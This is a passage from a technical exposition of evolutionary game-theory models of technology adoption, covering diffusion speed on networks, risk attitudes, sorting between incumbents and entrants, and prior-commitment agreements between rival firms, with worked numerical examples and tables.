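With g = 1.5 and η = 5%, for example, the worst arrangement at 50% adoption has about 46% of firms surrounded by adopters, while the other 54% have only 8% of their neighbours on the new technology. Most of the adopters' influence then falls on firms that would adopt anyway. Even so, a random revising firm chooses the new technology with probability 51.45%, 1.45 percentage points above the current share, and the gap is wider at every lower share. Adoption therefore rises by an average of at least 0.0145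 per revision per firm until it reaches one half. Since adoption can't exceed 1, the expected time to reach one half is at most 1/0.0145, or about 69 revisions per firm.

Kreindler and Young state the result for any finite network as under 80 revision periods at a payoff gain of 150% and an error rate of 5%. Working out their formula for other cases gives these approximate limits, in revisions per firm:

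| Payoff gain (g) | η = 5% | η = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No general limit | 63 |
| 1 | 181 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 22 |
| 2 | 52 | 21 |

For regular networks, a finer argument cuts these figures by more than half. A better technology can reduce them only so far, because the formula never gives less than 2/η, which is 40 revisions at η = 5%. Beyond a payoff gain of about 2, doubling the error rate reduces them far more than any further improvement in the technology.

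The theorem's limits hold for any number of firms, but their length in calendar time depends on how often firms revise their choices. In Kreindler and Young's example, a communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and people reconsider their choice every week with an initial error rate of 10%. The new technology becomes widely used in less than seven months. If factories reconsidered their machinery every ten years, the same number of revisions would take up to 270 years.

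In irregular networks, the limit applies to the time until a weighted share of adopters reaches one half. Kreindler and Young weight each adopter by its number of links, since well-connected adopters are more visible. In a star network, where 99 firms each deal only with one central firm, the weighted share reaches one half as soon as the central firm adopts, even though only 1% of firms then use the new technology.

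And the 0.83 refers to the table with zero payoffs for mismatches. For other tables, the quantity that has to exceed 0.83 is

((a − c) − (d − b)) / (d − b).

In the 4/0/2/3 example, this is −1/3. To pass the threshold, the new technology's shared payoff would have to rise from 4 to about 7.5, two and a half times that of the old one. Whether an 83% improvement is enough depends on what the new technology's users would earn while they wait for others to adopt it.

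### Networks that change, and links that go one way

In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extended the result to networks that change over time and to one-way links, as when a small supplier watches a large customer that ignores it. They count each adopting firm once, regardless of its links. Their method also covers several innovations competing at the same time and many kinds of noise besides the logit rule.

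As in the previous section's example of network benefits, the new technology in the model has a stand-alone advantage, s, and firms with the same technology each get a matching benefit, m. The tipping share is (m − s)/(2m) if m exceeds s.

Their proof replaces the response curve with a straight line that lies on or below it and meets it at full adoption. A firm that followed the line would usually copy a random neighbour and occasionally toss a weighted coin. For the curve with g = 1.5 and η = 5%, it would toss the coin in 3% of its revisions, and the coin would come up "new" 98% of the time. Every copied choice traces back to a coin toss or to the all-old starting point, so in time nearly all choices come from tosses weighted towards the new technology. The difficulty is that many firms may have copied the same toss, and much of the mathematics deals with how far this can delay adoption.

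A more general limit is looser. For the same curve, the formula of Arieli and colleagues gives about 420 revisions per firm until half the firms adopt, compared with 69 for the link-weighted share. Their analysis of large regular networks gives about 24. These numbers differ mainly because they rest on stronger or weaker assumptions about the network, and the largest shouldn't be read as a forecast.

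The method fails if the stand-alone advantage is small compared with the matching benefit, or if there is too little noise. The straight line then starts below zero, and for some families of networks the expected wait for even a low level of adoption grows without limit as the network gets larger. The old objection therefore still applies to modest improvements among similar firms, which may well be the most common kind.

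### Firms that like or dislike risk

All these results assume that a firm cares only about its average payoff. In a matching game the riskier technology is often the one that would pay most if everybody used it, so a firm's attitude to risk affects how easily the market tips. Mohammadi and colleagues value an uncertain payoff at

(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θ × payoff)),

where θ is the attitude to risk. A positive θ gives extra weight to the best outcomes and describes a firm that likes risk, while a negative θ gives extra weight to the worst ones. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. Firms respond to these values instead of average payoffs, and the tipping share becomes

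x° = (e^(θd) − e^(θb)) / ((e^(θa) − e^(θc)) + (e^(θd) − e^(θb))).

The following table applies this to the 4/0/2/3 game and to the game with zero payoffs for mismatches and g = 1.

| θ | Tipping share, 4/0/2/3 game | Tipping share, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 89% | 42% |
| −0.5 | 77% | 38% |
| 0 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 27% |
| 1 | 29% | 21% |

In the 4/0/2/3 game, attitudes to risk can change which technology wins. The new technology offers both the best payoff (4) and the worst (0), so it appeals more to firms that like risk than to cautious ones. If mistakes have a fixed probability, the long-run winner changes where the tipping share crosses one half, at θ ≈ 0.28. This taste for risk is not extreme, since a firm with θ = 0.28 values an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.5, compared with the average payoff of 2. The logit rule produces the same kind of reversal, though the cutoff may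 differ.

In the game with g = 1, the new technology wins in the long run however cautious firms are, because the tipping share stays below one half at every θ. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this for any technology that gives a higher payoff when shared and at least as high a payoff in a mismatch. Greater caution still lengthens the wait, since a tipping share of 42% takes more mistakes to reach than one of 33%.

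The risk in this model comes only from a firm not knowing which firm it will meet next. A firm that deals with hundreds of others in a year earns close to the average payoff whatever its attitude to risk, so the effect should be weaker for it than the table suggests. The effect should be strongest for firms that do most of their business with one or two partners. The long-run results also require a large population, and the number of firms needed may grow without limit as θ approaches the cutoff.

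### What these results leave out

Like the adopters in Arthur's model, firms in these models look only at what others are doing now. A firm that instead expects the whole market to settle soon on one technology should adopt the new one if it thinks the chance of a switch is above 1/(2 + g), which is also the tipping share. With g = 1 the threshold is 1/3, so a firm that sees a 40% chance of a switch would adopt even if no other firm had, while a firm that looks only at current shares would not.

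Switching costs work against the new technology, and the waiting times are sensitive to them. Suppose g = 1 and a switch in either direction costs 0.1, a tenth of what the old technology earns in one period. Without mistakes, users of the old technology switch only once adoption passes 37%, and users of the new one go back only if adoption falls below 30%, so nobody switches while adoption is between 30% and 37%.

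Switching costs can still stall adoption under the logit rule. If the noise would produce a 5% error rate when switching is free, adding the switching cost lowers the chance of adopting the new technology when nobody has it to 3.8%. This restores the low resting point. In a large market where every firm responds to the overall share, adoption stalls at about 7%, even though the payoff gain of 1 is well above the 0.74 that suffices when switching is free. As in Radi and Westerhoff's model of green technology, the stall depends on firms having short horizons.

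The models also assume that firms know the payoffs. Arieli and colleagues do this deliberately, to separate the delay from waiting for others to adopt from the delay from learning whether the innovation is any good. Real adopters face both, and a firm that is unsure about quality may learn from its neighbours' results as well as benefit from using the same technology as they do. The time needed for learning could make diffusion much slower than the limits above, even where the payoff gain and the error rate easily meet the conditions.

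## Which firms get the better technology when firms are not alike?

The models so far have mostly drawn both firms in a meeting from one population. Suppose instead that a market has incumbents and entrants, and that every firm competes with one of the other kind. Let x be the share of incumbents using H and y the share of entrants using H. Firms copy only their own kind, so the replicator equation becomes a pair:

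dx/dt = x(1 − x) [(a − c)y + (b − d)(1 − y)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y) [(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

In the b_H = 3 market at α = 0.5, the brackets are 2 − 2.5y and 2 − 2.5x. Both are zero when 80% of each kind of firm uses H, which is also where a single population settles. With two populations, this point is a saddle. If both kinds start at 85%, both fall back towards 80%. But if 85% of incumbents and 75% of entrants use H, incumbents meet few enough H-rivals for H to be the more profitable choice, while entrants meet too many. The incumbents' share then rises and the entrants' share falls, so the gap keeps widening.

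The gap between the incumbents' and entrants' shares of H-firms stops widening when all incumbents use H and all entrants use L, or the reverse. An H-firm then earns 2 and would earn 0 by switching, while an L-firm earns 1 and would earn 0.5 by switching. The group that starts with the larger share of H-firms ends up with H, however small its lead. *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) classifies all games with two roles and two options each. When the mixed states are saddles, almost every starting point leads to one of two opposite outcomes.

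Firms now earn an average of 1.5 instead of 0.8, the same 1.5 they would earn under an arranged split, but without coordinating. This gain occurs only where firms want to use different technologies. In the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5, H still dominates and both kinds of firm adopt it.

### Sorting by a label that does not affect profit

Incumbents and entrants have the same payoffs in this example, so the label affects their choices only because firms can see it. Biologists developed this idea for animal fights. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) considered strategies that depend on an animal's role, such as territory owner or intruder. For firms, such a rule might be that the older firm uses H and the younger uses L.

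If all firms follow the age rule and each is the older one half the time, each earns 1.5 on average. A firm that always used H would earn 1.25, one that always used L would earn 0.5, and one that reversed the rule would earn 0.25. The rule can also invade the 80% mixture, because a rare follower earns 0.8 like everyone else but does better whenever it meets another follower.

Selten (1988; working paper 1978), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, proved that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. If entrants mix, H and L must pay them equally, so an entrant that always uses H does as well as the rest. In a single population, firms that always used H would start to meet each other and lose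 money, which would restore the mixture. Entrants never meet other entrants, so they don't face these losses and nothing restores their mixture.

Labels can also work when they are unreliable. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria...* shows that, for labels with no effect on payoffs, the stable outcomes are exactly the strict symmetric correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a private signal and does strictly better by following it if others follow theirs. For the b_H = 3 market, this implies an average profit above 0.8 and no higher than 1.5. The age rule would remain stable even if both firms believed they were the older one in nearly two thirds of meetings, provided they never both believed they were the younger.

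An animal can choose a strategy for each contest, but a firm that has installed one technology cannot use H against younger rivals and L against older ones. Sorting by role therefore suits firms whose role is fixed, or choices that firms make separately for each contract.

A firm with a fixed role may still compete with its own kind. Suppose the two kinds are equally numerous in the b_H = 3 market. If less than half of a firm's meetings are with the other kind, the 80% mixture is stable again. If more than 80% of its meetings are with the other kind, the kinds sort completely. Between 50% and 80%, one kind uses only H and the other mixes. At 65%, for example, all incumbents and 43% of entrants might use H. *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games* also finds three regions, one of which does not occur in the usual one- and two-population models. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez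 and Normann (2021) extend the analysis to all symmetric games with two options and use the term "hybrid" for outcomes where only one kind mixes.

Sorting also depends on how firms gather information. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, show that mixing can be stable in two populations when firms revise their choices based on small samples. In the b_H = 3 market, complete sorting is unstable if half the firms of each kind look at one rival, half look at four, and each firm chooses the best reply to what it sees. If 1% of incumbents stray to L, about 2.5% of entrants see at least one of them and switch to H. An incumbent moves to L only if every entrant it looks at uses H. Half the incumbents look at just one entrant, and 2.5% of that half see an H-firm, so about 1.25% of all incumbents move to L, more than the 1% that first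 strayed. The market settles with about 62% of each kind on H. Firms that know the true market shares would not behave this way, so sorting should be more reliable where those shares are public.

### When H suits one kind better

Now let H cost incumbents z less than it costs entrants. The incumbents' bracket becomes 2 + z − 2.5y, and the entrants' stays the same. With z = 0.25, the mixed rest point has 80% of incumbents and 90% of entrants on H. Making H cheaper for incumbents raises the entrants' share because more entrants must use H before incumbents are indifferent between the two technologies. The rest point is a saddle, so we should not expect to observe these shares.

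What matters is how the boundary between the two outcomes moves. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues show that a certain combination of the shares stays constant along every path. In this market it is

2 ln x + 0.5 ln(1 − x) − (2 + z) ln y − (0.5 − z) ln(1 − y).

The boundary is the curve through the saddle along which this keeps its saddle value and both shares rise together. If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, the area on the incumbents' side gives their chance of getting H:

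| Incumbents' cost advantage (z) | Starting points from which incumbents get H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 59% |
| Just below 0.5 | 72% |
| Above 0.5 | 100% |

Above 0.5, H is better for incumbents whatever entrants do, and entrants then do best with L, so only one outcome remains. The jump from 72% to 100% means that the opposite outcome disappears abruptly. Just below 0.5, more than a quarter of starting points still lead to entrants using H and incumbents using L, even though H costs incumbents less. A larger benefit has the same effect as a lower cost. H dominates for incumbents if its benefit to them is above 4 while its benefit to entrants stays at 3.

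Making H more expensive for entrants is much less effective. With an extra cost of 0.5, both outcomes remain stable, and incumbents get H from about 65% of starting points. The opposite outcome, in which entrants have H and incumbents have L, disappears only when the extra cost exceeds 2. This is because an incumbent in that outcome would lose only 0.5 by switching to H, while an entrant would lose 2 by switching to L. A government that wanted incumbents to have H could rule out the opposite outcome by giving them a subsidy of just over 0.5, whereas a tax on entrants would have to be four times as large.

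The same pattern appears in Gaunersdorfer and colleagues' model of fights over territory. Suppose owners win 60% of serious fights and losing one lowers an animal's payoff by 10. If the territory is worth 5 to both animals, the convention that owners fight and intruders give way is stable, but so is the reverse, which they call paradoxical. If the territory is worth 8, owners gain from fighting even an intruder that fights back, so only the first convention is stable.

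### When each kind prefers its own standard

In a matching game, both kinds want a common standard but may disagree about which. Call the incumbents' favourite I and the entrants' favourite E. The payoffs below, with the incumbent's first, come from Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, who use them for partnerships between species:

| | Entrant uses I | Entrant uses E |
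|---|---|---|
| Incumbent uses I | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Incumbent uses E | k, k | 1, 2 |

Here k is what each firm earns when each uses the other's favourite. If the two standards do not work together, k = 0 and the game is the usual battle of the sexes. If we rename each kind's favourite H, the table becomes a differentiation game with a = 0, b = 2, c = 1 and d = k. Any result about which kind of firm gets its preferred standard is therefore also a result about which kind gets H.

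When the two populations are large, which kind of firm wins depends on the starting shares and on how fast each kind responds. Suppose k = 0 and incumbents revise far faster than entrants. If more than a third of entrants start on I, incumbents settle on it and entrants then follow. Incumbents therefore win from two thirds of starting points, compared with half if both kinds were equally fast. At k = 1.5, incumbents settle on I only if more than two thirds of entrants start there, so they win from a third of starting points.

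The advantage of being slow when k is above 1 is called the Red King effect. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann described it in 2003, and its name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which the faster side wins. Speed helps when each kind of firm uses the other's favourite technology, because the first to switch gets its own favourite, but it hurts when each kind already uses its own favourite, because the first to switch gives that up. Which situation covers more starting points depends on k.

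Mutations let the market switch standards, and over a long enough period the starting point stops mattering. Veller and Hayward (2016), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, calculate the long-run result for k = 0. The calculation is easier than for one population because all incumbents use the same standard while a mutant spreads among entrants. The mutant's advantage therefore stays constant, and a simple formula gives its chance of taking over.

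If both populations have N firms and selection strength w, which measures how strongly profit affects copying, the market spends equal time on each of the two common standards. It spends 1/(1 + w)^(N − 1) times as long with each kind of firm on its own favourite as it does on either standard, and 1/(1 + 2w)^(N − 1) times as long with each kind on the other's favourite. With N = 20 and w = 0.1, each standard prevails about 46% of the time, and both kinds use their own favourites at once about 7% of the time. With 100 firms of each kind, the two kinds almost never use different technologies.

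Mutation rates do not appear in these formulas, even if one kind experiments far more than the other. The kind that experiments more is usually the one that gives way when the standards differ, but it is also usually the one that abandons a common standard, and the two effects cancel. Veller and colleagues then let the populations differ in one respect at a time. The table shows whether each difference helps a kind to get its favourite:

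| What a kind does more | Low k, short run | Low k, long run | High k, short run | High k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises more often | Helps | No effect | Hurts | No effect |
| Experiments more often | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Responds more strongly to profit | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |
| Has more firms | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |

The short-run entries come from computations with particular parameter values. The long-run entries are exact when mutations are very rare, but those for selection strength and size assume small differences between fairly large populations. In the long run, the dividing line between low and high k is 1/(1 + w), slightly below 1.

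When k is low, the long-run results favour firms that keep their preferred technology even when it earns them less. Firms leave a common standard only if one kind first switches to a technology that earns it less. This loss is smallest, at 1 per firm, when the kind that had given up its favourite technology returns to it. That switch happens more easily if the kind is small or barely responds to profit. The other kind may then switch too.

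The adoption game behaves like the low-k case, because an L-firm loses only 0.5 by moving to H while an H-firm loses 2 by moving to L. If the b_H = 3 market has 100 firms of each kind and they use Fermi copying, with imitation strength 0.1 for incumbents and 0.12 for entrants, the ratio of incumbents' time with H to entrants' time with H is approximately e^(0.5 × 0.02 × 99), or 2.7. Incumbents have H about 73% of the time because they respond slightly less to profit differences. With equal imitation strengths of 0.1, a market of 90 incumbents and 110 entrants gives the same ratio.

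The time such results take is a serious limitation. Veller and colleagues report that, with 100 individuals of each kind and k = 0.8, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 cuts its relative success by 30%. But they also estimate that the wait for the long run is proportional to e^(Nw)/(Nw × mutation rate). If the constant of proportionality is near 1, a mutation rate of 0.001 gives a wait of about 200 million revisions per firm in this example. They accept that short-run results apply when populations are large and selection is strong. In their computations with 50 individuals of each kind and w = 0.05, the long run arrives after 1,000 to 10,000 revisions per individual, which is still slow for firms that revise once a year.

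### Does the larger group win?

The effect of size also depends on the revision rule. Mohammadi and colleagues count the mistakes needed to leave each common standard under best response. Mistakes in either population can start the change, so the smaller of the two populations' counts matters. In the k = 0 game with 60 incumbents and 100 entrants, leaving standard I takes only 20 incumbents using E by mistake, because entrants return to E once a third of their partners use it. Leaving E takes 34 mistakes by entrants. E, the standard preferred by the larger population, therefore wins in the long run.

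Under copying, the smaller kind had the advantage. The result depends on the revision rule because a population of copying firms has to change over completely, even though profit favors the old technology, before the other population responds. Best-responding firms react as soon as enough of their partners have changed, and a small population reaches that number with fewer mistakes. I would not predict which kind gets its standard from size alone, without knowing how firms revise their choices.

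Mohammadi and colleagues also give the two populations different attitudes to risk. In their example, with 100 firms in each, the payoffs are:

| | Population 2 uses standard 1 | Population 2 uses standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 uses standard 1 | 7, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Population 1 uses standard 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |

Population 1 prefers the first standard, but the second guarantees it a payoff of 4. If firms care only about average payoffs, it takes 50 mistakes to leave the first standard and 34 to leave the second, so the first prevails in the long run. If population 1 is cautious enough, with θ below about −0.23, the first standard takes fewer mistakes to leave than the second, and the second prevails.

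Their simulations show the same shift, but they are weak evidence about the long run. Each run lasts 1,500 revisions and the probability of a mistake is about 0.000045, so most runs contain no mistakes. The runs mainly show where a market that starts evenly split between the two technologies goes when firms follow their best replies.

As with one population, a standard wins in the long run, regardless of firms' attitudes to risk, if it gives every firm at least as high a payoff as the other standard does, both when firms share a standard and when their standards differ. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this for fixed mistake rates and for the logit rule in large populations, as long as neither population is entirely indifferent between the standards. No standard can meet this condition when the two kinds of firm prefer different standards. The general two-population case under the logit rule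 remains open.

The market may also keep both standards if firms deal with their own kind and the other kind. Neary (2012), in *Competing conventions*, studies two groups in which everyone interacts with everyone else, across both groups. Both groups can keep their own standards in equilibrium if the smaller group's preference is strong enough. Suppose firms earn nothing from a mismatch and 1 from sharing their less preferred standard. A group with 20% of the firms will keep its own standard only if its members earn more than 4 from sharing it, because switching would give them access to four times as many partners.

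Firms could avoid this choice by using whichever standard suits each partner. In Rozzi's *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, a player can pay to learn its partner's group. The long-run outcome depends on group sizes, the strength of preferences and the price of this information. If the price is too high, no player buys the information.

### Firms and their customers

The two populations can also be firms and consumers, as in *Survival of technologies* (Prado, Kadota and Soromenho, 2003). Each firm and each consumer chooses between two technologies, such as VHS and Betamax. A sale takes place only if a firm and a consumer who meet have chosen the same one. Firms move towards the technology with the higher profit per sale, while consumers move towards the one whose value to them exceeds its price by more. The price of a technology rises when more consumers than firms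 have chosen it.

When consumers value the two technologies equally, costs decide the outcome. Suppose each technology's unit cost is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with its share of firms. If the fixed amounts are 0.3 and 0.2, and each cost rises by 0.2 as its technology goes from no firms to all of them, the technology with the higher fixed amount keeps 25% of firms, because both technologies then cost 0.35. If costs do not depend on market share, the cheaper technology takes over from any starting point. If costs fall as a technology spreads, the mixture is unstable, and firms can get locked in to the more expensive technology if enough of them start with it.

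Prado and colleagues show that when consumers prefer what most others buy, the mixture of technologies is always unstable, even if costs rise with market share and firms alone would have kept both. If consumers instead prefer what few others buy, the mixture is stable unless costs fall with market share and prices adjust too slowly. For two equally good technologies whose costs each fall by 0.5 as the share of firms using them rises from zero to one, the mixture is stable only if the price-adjustment rate is above 0.25.

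Prado and colleagues conclude that only one technology may survive below such a limit. I doubt this follows from the instability of the mixture. When nearly everyone buys one product, these consumers value the rare product at close to 1, the highest possible price, and the common one at almost nothing. They would start buying the rare product again at any price below 1, so continuing swings in market share seem at least as likely as lock-in.

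## Can prior agreements make rival firms choose different technologies?

Incumbents and entrants can sort themselves between H and L because each firm knows which kind it is. Two firms with no such difference could agree by contract, before they invest, which technology each will take. In the 2020 model by Ogbo and colleagues, a firm offers its rival a deal in which one takes H, the other takes L, and the H-firm shares its profit. A shorter version of the model appeared as *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment* (2019). In earlier models of this type, both sides promise to cooperate and earn the same from it. When firms agree to choose different technologies, one gets the worse technology, so the terms have to compensate it.

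### The terms of a deal

The proposer picks the technology it wants and asks its rival to use the other one. If the rival accepts, the proposer pays an arrangement cost, ε, to make the deal reliable, which might represent legal fees and monitoring. Once both firms have earned their profits, the H-firm pays the L-firm compensation of θ₁ if the proposer took H, or θ₂ if the proposer took L. A firm that accepts a deal and then uses the wrong technology owes the other a penalty, δ. If the rival refuses, neither firm pays anything and the proposer uses H.

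Firms follow one of eight strategies and copy each other by the Fermi rule:

| Strategy | Proposes a deal? | Accepts a deal? | Keeps to it? | Technology without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP (wants H) | Yes | Yes | Yes | H |
| LP (wants L) | Yes | Yes | Yes | H |
| HC | No | Yes | Yes | H |
| LC | No | Yes | Yes | L |
| HN | No | No | | H |
| LN | No | No | | L |
| HF | No | Yes | No | H |
| LF | No | Yes | No | L |

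Ogbo and colleagues call a deal fair if both firms end up with the same profit after the arrangement cost. When the proposer takes H, this requires b − ε − θ₁ = c + θ₁. When it takes L, it requires c − ε + θ₂ = b − θ₂. The fair payments are therefore

θ₁ = (b − c − ε)/2 and θ₂ = (b − c + ε)/2,

and each firm ends up with (b + c − ε)/2. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 1, the accounts look like this:

| | Profit from technology | Arrangement cost | Compensation | Final profit |
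|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer with H | 5 | −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Its partner with L | 1 | 0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Proposer with L | 1 | −1 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| Its partner with H | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The payments also split the arrangement cost evenly, so a firm doesn't mind which technology it gets and saves nothing by waiting for its rival to propose.

### When agreements spread

In the b_H = 6 market with α = 0.5, every firm uses H and earns 2 if there are no agreements. A lone proposer among firms that refuse all deals still earns 2, because it pays ε only when another firm signs. If a second proposer appears, each earns 2.5 from the other. Among firms that accept deals but never propose them, a lone proposer earns 2.5 immediately. Agreements can therefore start from a single firm in this market, unlike a new technology in a matching game.

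Ogbo and colleagues treat proposing as viable if it is risk-dominant against all six strategies that do not propose. The comparison with HN, which refuses and uses H, shows how the calculation goes. A proposer earns (b + c − ε)/2 against another proposer and a against HN, while HN earns a against both. The proposer's total is higher if ε is less than b + c − 2a. Under fair terms, all six comparisons reduce to two conditions:

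ε < b + c − 2 max{a, d}

δ > (3ε − b − c + 2 max{a, d}) / 4.

The first condition requires that arranging a split cost less than the two firms jointly gain from it. In the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5, this means ε must be below 2. If ε = 1, the penalty must exceed 0.25.

If H and L cost the same and the penalty is large enough, the first condition becomes a limit on the market-sharing factor:

α < 1/2 + (b_L − ε) / (2b_H).

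| Arrangement cost (ε) | Agreements viable below, b_H = 6 | Agreements viable below, b_H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | α = 0.658 | α = 0.817 |
| 1 | α = 0.583 | α = 0.667 |
| 2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5 |

Ogbo and colleagues report the thresholds for b_H = 6, and the others follow from the same formula. In their simulations, which set δ at 6, proposers dominate below roughly these values of α and give way to HN and HC above them, at all three imitation strengths. They also conclude that a higher benefit ratio lowers the threshold, but under the formula this is true only when ε is less than b_L. At ε = 2 the ratio makes no difference, and at ε = 3 the threshold rises from 0.33 for b_H = 3 to 0.42 for b_H = 6.

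### What the penalty has to deter

The penalty δ can be small (0.25) because a firm already earns less by breaching an agreement, as the 2020 model defines breach. A firm that promises to use L and then uses H earns 2 − δ, compared with 2.5 for keeping its promise. The penalty mainly reimburses the proposer, which has spent 1 on a deal that the other firm broke.

A more tempting breach is to use H as agreed but withhold the compensation. An H-firm that accepted a proposal from an L-firm would then earn 5 instead of 2.5, so only a penalty above 2.5 would deter it. None of the eight strategies includes this breach. Ogbo and colleagues leave out dishonest proposers, arguing that they do worse than firms that never propose, but this also depends on the penalty. A proposer that took H and withheld the 1.5 it owed would earn 4 − δ, which is more than the 2.5 it would earn by honoring the agreement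 if δ is below 1.5. The simulated penalty of 6 is large enough to deter all these breaches, but a penalty just above the published minimum would not be.

The agreement also depends on how the proposer responds to a refusal. In the b_H = 3 market at α = 0.5, a firm whose rival uses H would earn 1 with L but only 0.5 with H. The model's proposers use H anyway, which reduces what a firm can earn by refusing. If they switched to L, a firm that refused and used H would earn 2, twice what it gets from signing at ε = 1. The agreement thus relies on a threat that a profit-seeking firm might not carry out. This problem does not arise in the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5, because H is the better choice whatever the rival does.

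Viability in the sense of risk dominance also doesn't guarantee that everyone signs. With ε = 1.5 in the b_H = 3 market, each signatory earns 0.75. A firm that refuses and uses L earns 1 against a proposer, because the proposer then takes H and the two firms use different technologies without paying for an agreement. Such firms spread until they make up 11% of the market, with proposers making up the rest, and the average profit rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The rare-mutation method misses this outcome, as it does other lasting mixtures.

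### When agreements raise or lower profits

Ogbo and colleagues find that agreements raise the average payoff most when α is small and arranging them is cheap. The improvement fades at about the same α at which proposing stops being viable. Beyond that point, agreements either leave the average payoff unchanged or lower it, and they lower it more when imitation is weak. At β = 0.01, firms are better off without the option of agreements at α = 0.7 in the b_H = 6 market and at α = 0.9 in the b_H = 3 market.

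The payoffs explain both results. At ε = 1, two signatories in the b_H = 6 market earn 2.5 each at any α, because they never share a benefit. Two H-firms earn 0.2 each at α = 0.2, 2 at α = 0.5 and 3.2 at α = 0.7, so at α = 0.7 a deal leaves the two firms 1.4 worse off in total. Strong imitation soon eliminates firms that make such deals, but at β = 0.01 firms hardly react to the loss, and unprofitable agreements remain common.

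In the b_H = 3 market, the gain is much smaller than the shortcut implies if firms would otherwise settle at the 80% mixture.

### Who should get more of the gain?

In an appendix, Ogbo and colleagues drop the fair terms and vary θ₁ and θ₂ freely. Average profit is highest with strict proposers when competition is fierce, and with generous ones when it is mild. Strict proposers pay little if they have H and ask for a lot if they have L. Ogbo and colleagues conclude that proposers should adapt their offers to the level of competition in this way.

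Strict terms make sense under fierce competition because a firm has poor alternatives. In the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.2, a firm facing an H rival earns 1 with L and only 0.2 with H, so it would accept L for almost no compensation. At α = 0.5 it could earn 2 by also using H, so it needs at least 1 in compensation. An H-firm that has paid an arrangement cost of 1 can afford to pay up to 2, and the fair payment of 1.5 is midway between the two.

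The advice to be generous when competition is mild is less convincing. At α = 0.7 and ε = 1, two H-firms earn 6.4 between them, while two signatories earn 5, so no division of the 5 can make both firms better off. Generous terms probably raise the average payoff there by making proposers do so badly that firms stop making wasteful agreements. This benefits the market but gives a single firm little reason to be generous.

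The evolutionary model also has no bargaining. HC and LC firms accept any terms, and no strategy accepts good offers but rejects bad ones. If firms using such a strategy were common, strict proposers would sometimes end up without a partner.

### Paying firms to sign and to comply

In the 2025 model by Ogbo and colleagues, a third party organises the agreement and has a limited budget to support it. If both firms sign, they share the arrangement cost, and each earns (b + c − ε)/2 if both comply. Neither firm pays the other a penalty.

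A strategy now consists of three decisions: whether to sign, which technology to use if there is no agreement, and whether to comply if there is one. This gives eight strategies, but the four that don't sign produce only two kinds of behaviour, because the third decision never applies to them. A firm that breaks the agreement uses its default technology whatever its partner does. If its default is H, it keeps all the profit. If its default is L, it still takes the compensation from an honest partner, and the third party can't tell it from a compliant firm.

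The budget is u per firm. A fraction γ goes to rewards for every firm willing to sign, and the rest goes either to rewards for compliance or to fines for breach. In all three uses, one unit spent changes a firm's payoff by one unit. Ogbo and colleagues simulate 100 firms with α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and ε = 1, in the b_H = 6 and b_H = 3 markets (Games 1 and 2 in the paper), and measure how often firms coordinate under each policy.

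When the whole budget goes to compliance (γ = 0), more money brings more coordination in both markets, and rewards do better than fines at every budget. The advantage is larger in the b_H = 3 market. The payoffs before any incentives help to explain why the markets differ:

| | b_H = 6 | b_H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two firms that comply | 2.5 | 1 |
| Firm that keeps H and withholds payment from a compliant partner | 4.5 | 1.5 |
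| Its compliant partner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each of two signatories that both break the deal with H | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each of two firms that use H without signing | 2 | 0.5 |

By the risk-dominance test, complying and cheating are tied in the b_H = 3 market, since 1 + 0.5 equals 1.5 + 0. Any spending on compliance, whether as a reward or as a fine, therefore makes complying risk-dominant. In the b_H = 6 market, cheating scores 6 and complying scores 3. Complying becomes risk-dominant there only if spending exceeds 1.5 per firm, so the simulated budgets of around 1 are too small.

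A compliance reward and a fine of the same size are equally effective at making compliance more profitable than cheating, but only the reward also makes signing honestly more attractive than staying out. In the b_H = 3 market with u = 1, firms that sign and comply earn 2 each with the reward and 1 with only the threat of a fine. Staying out with H pays 3α − 1, so by the same test signing loses its advantage above α = 2/3 under fines but keeps it at every α under rewards. In the simulations, coordination falls sharply under fines once α exceeds 0.4 but stays high under rewards up to about 0.7.

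### How to split the budget

The idea of dividing a budget between participation and compliance comes from *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), a model of promises to cooperate. In the technology game, the best division depends on the market. With u = 1, Ogbo and colleagues find:

| | Compliance rewards | Fines for breach |
|---|---|---|
| b_H = 6 | Coordination is low and falls steadily towards zero as γ rises | Coordination is very low, with a slight peak near γ = 0.2 |
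| b_H = 3 | Coordination is near its maximum until γ passes 0.9 | Coordination peaks near γ = 0.6, then drops suddenly |

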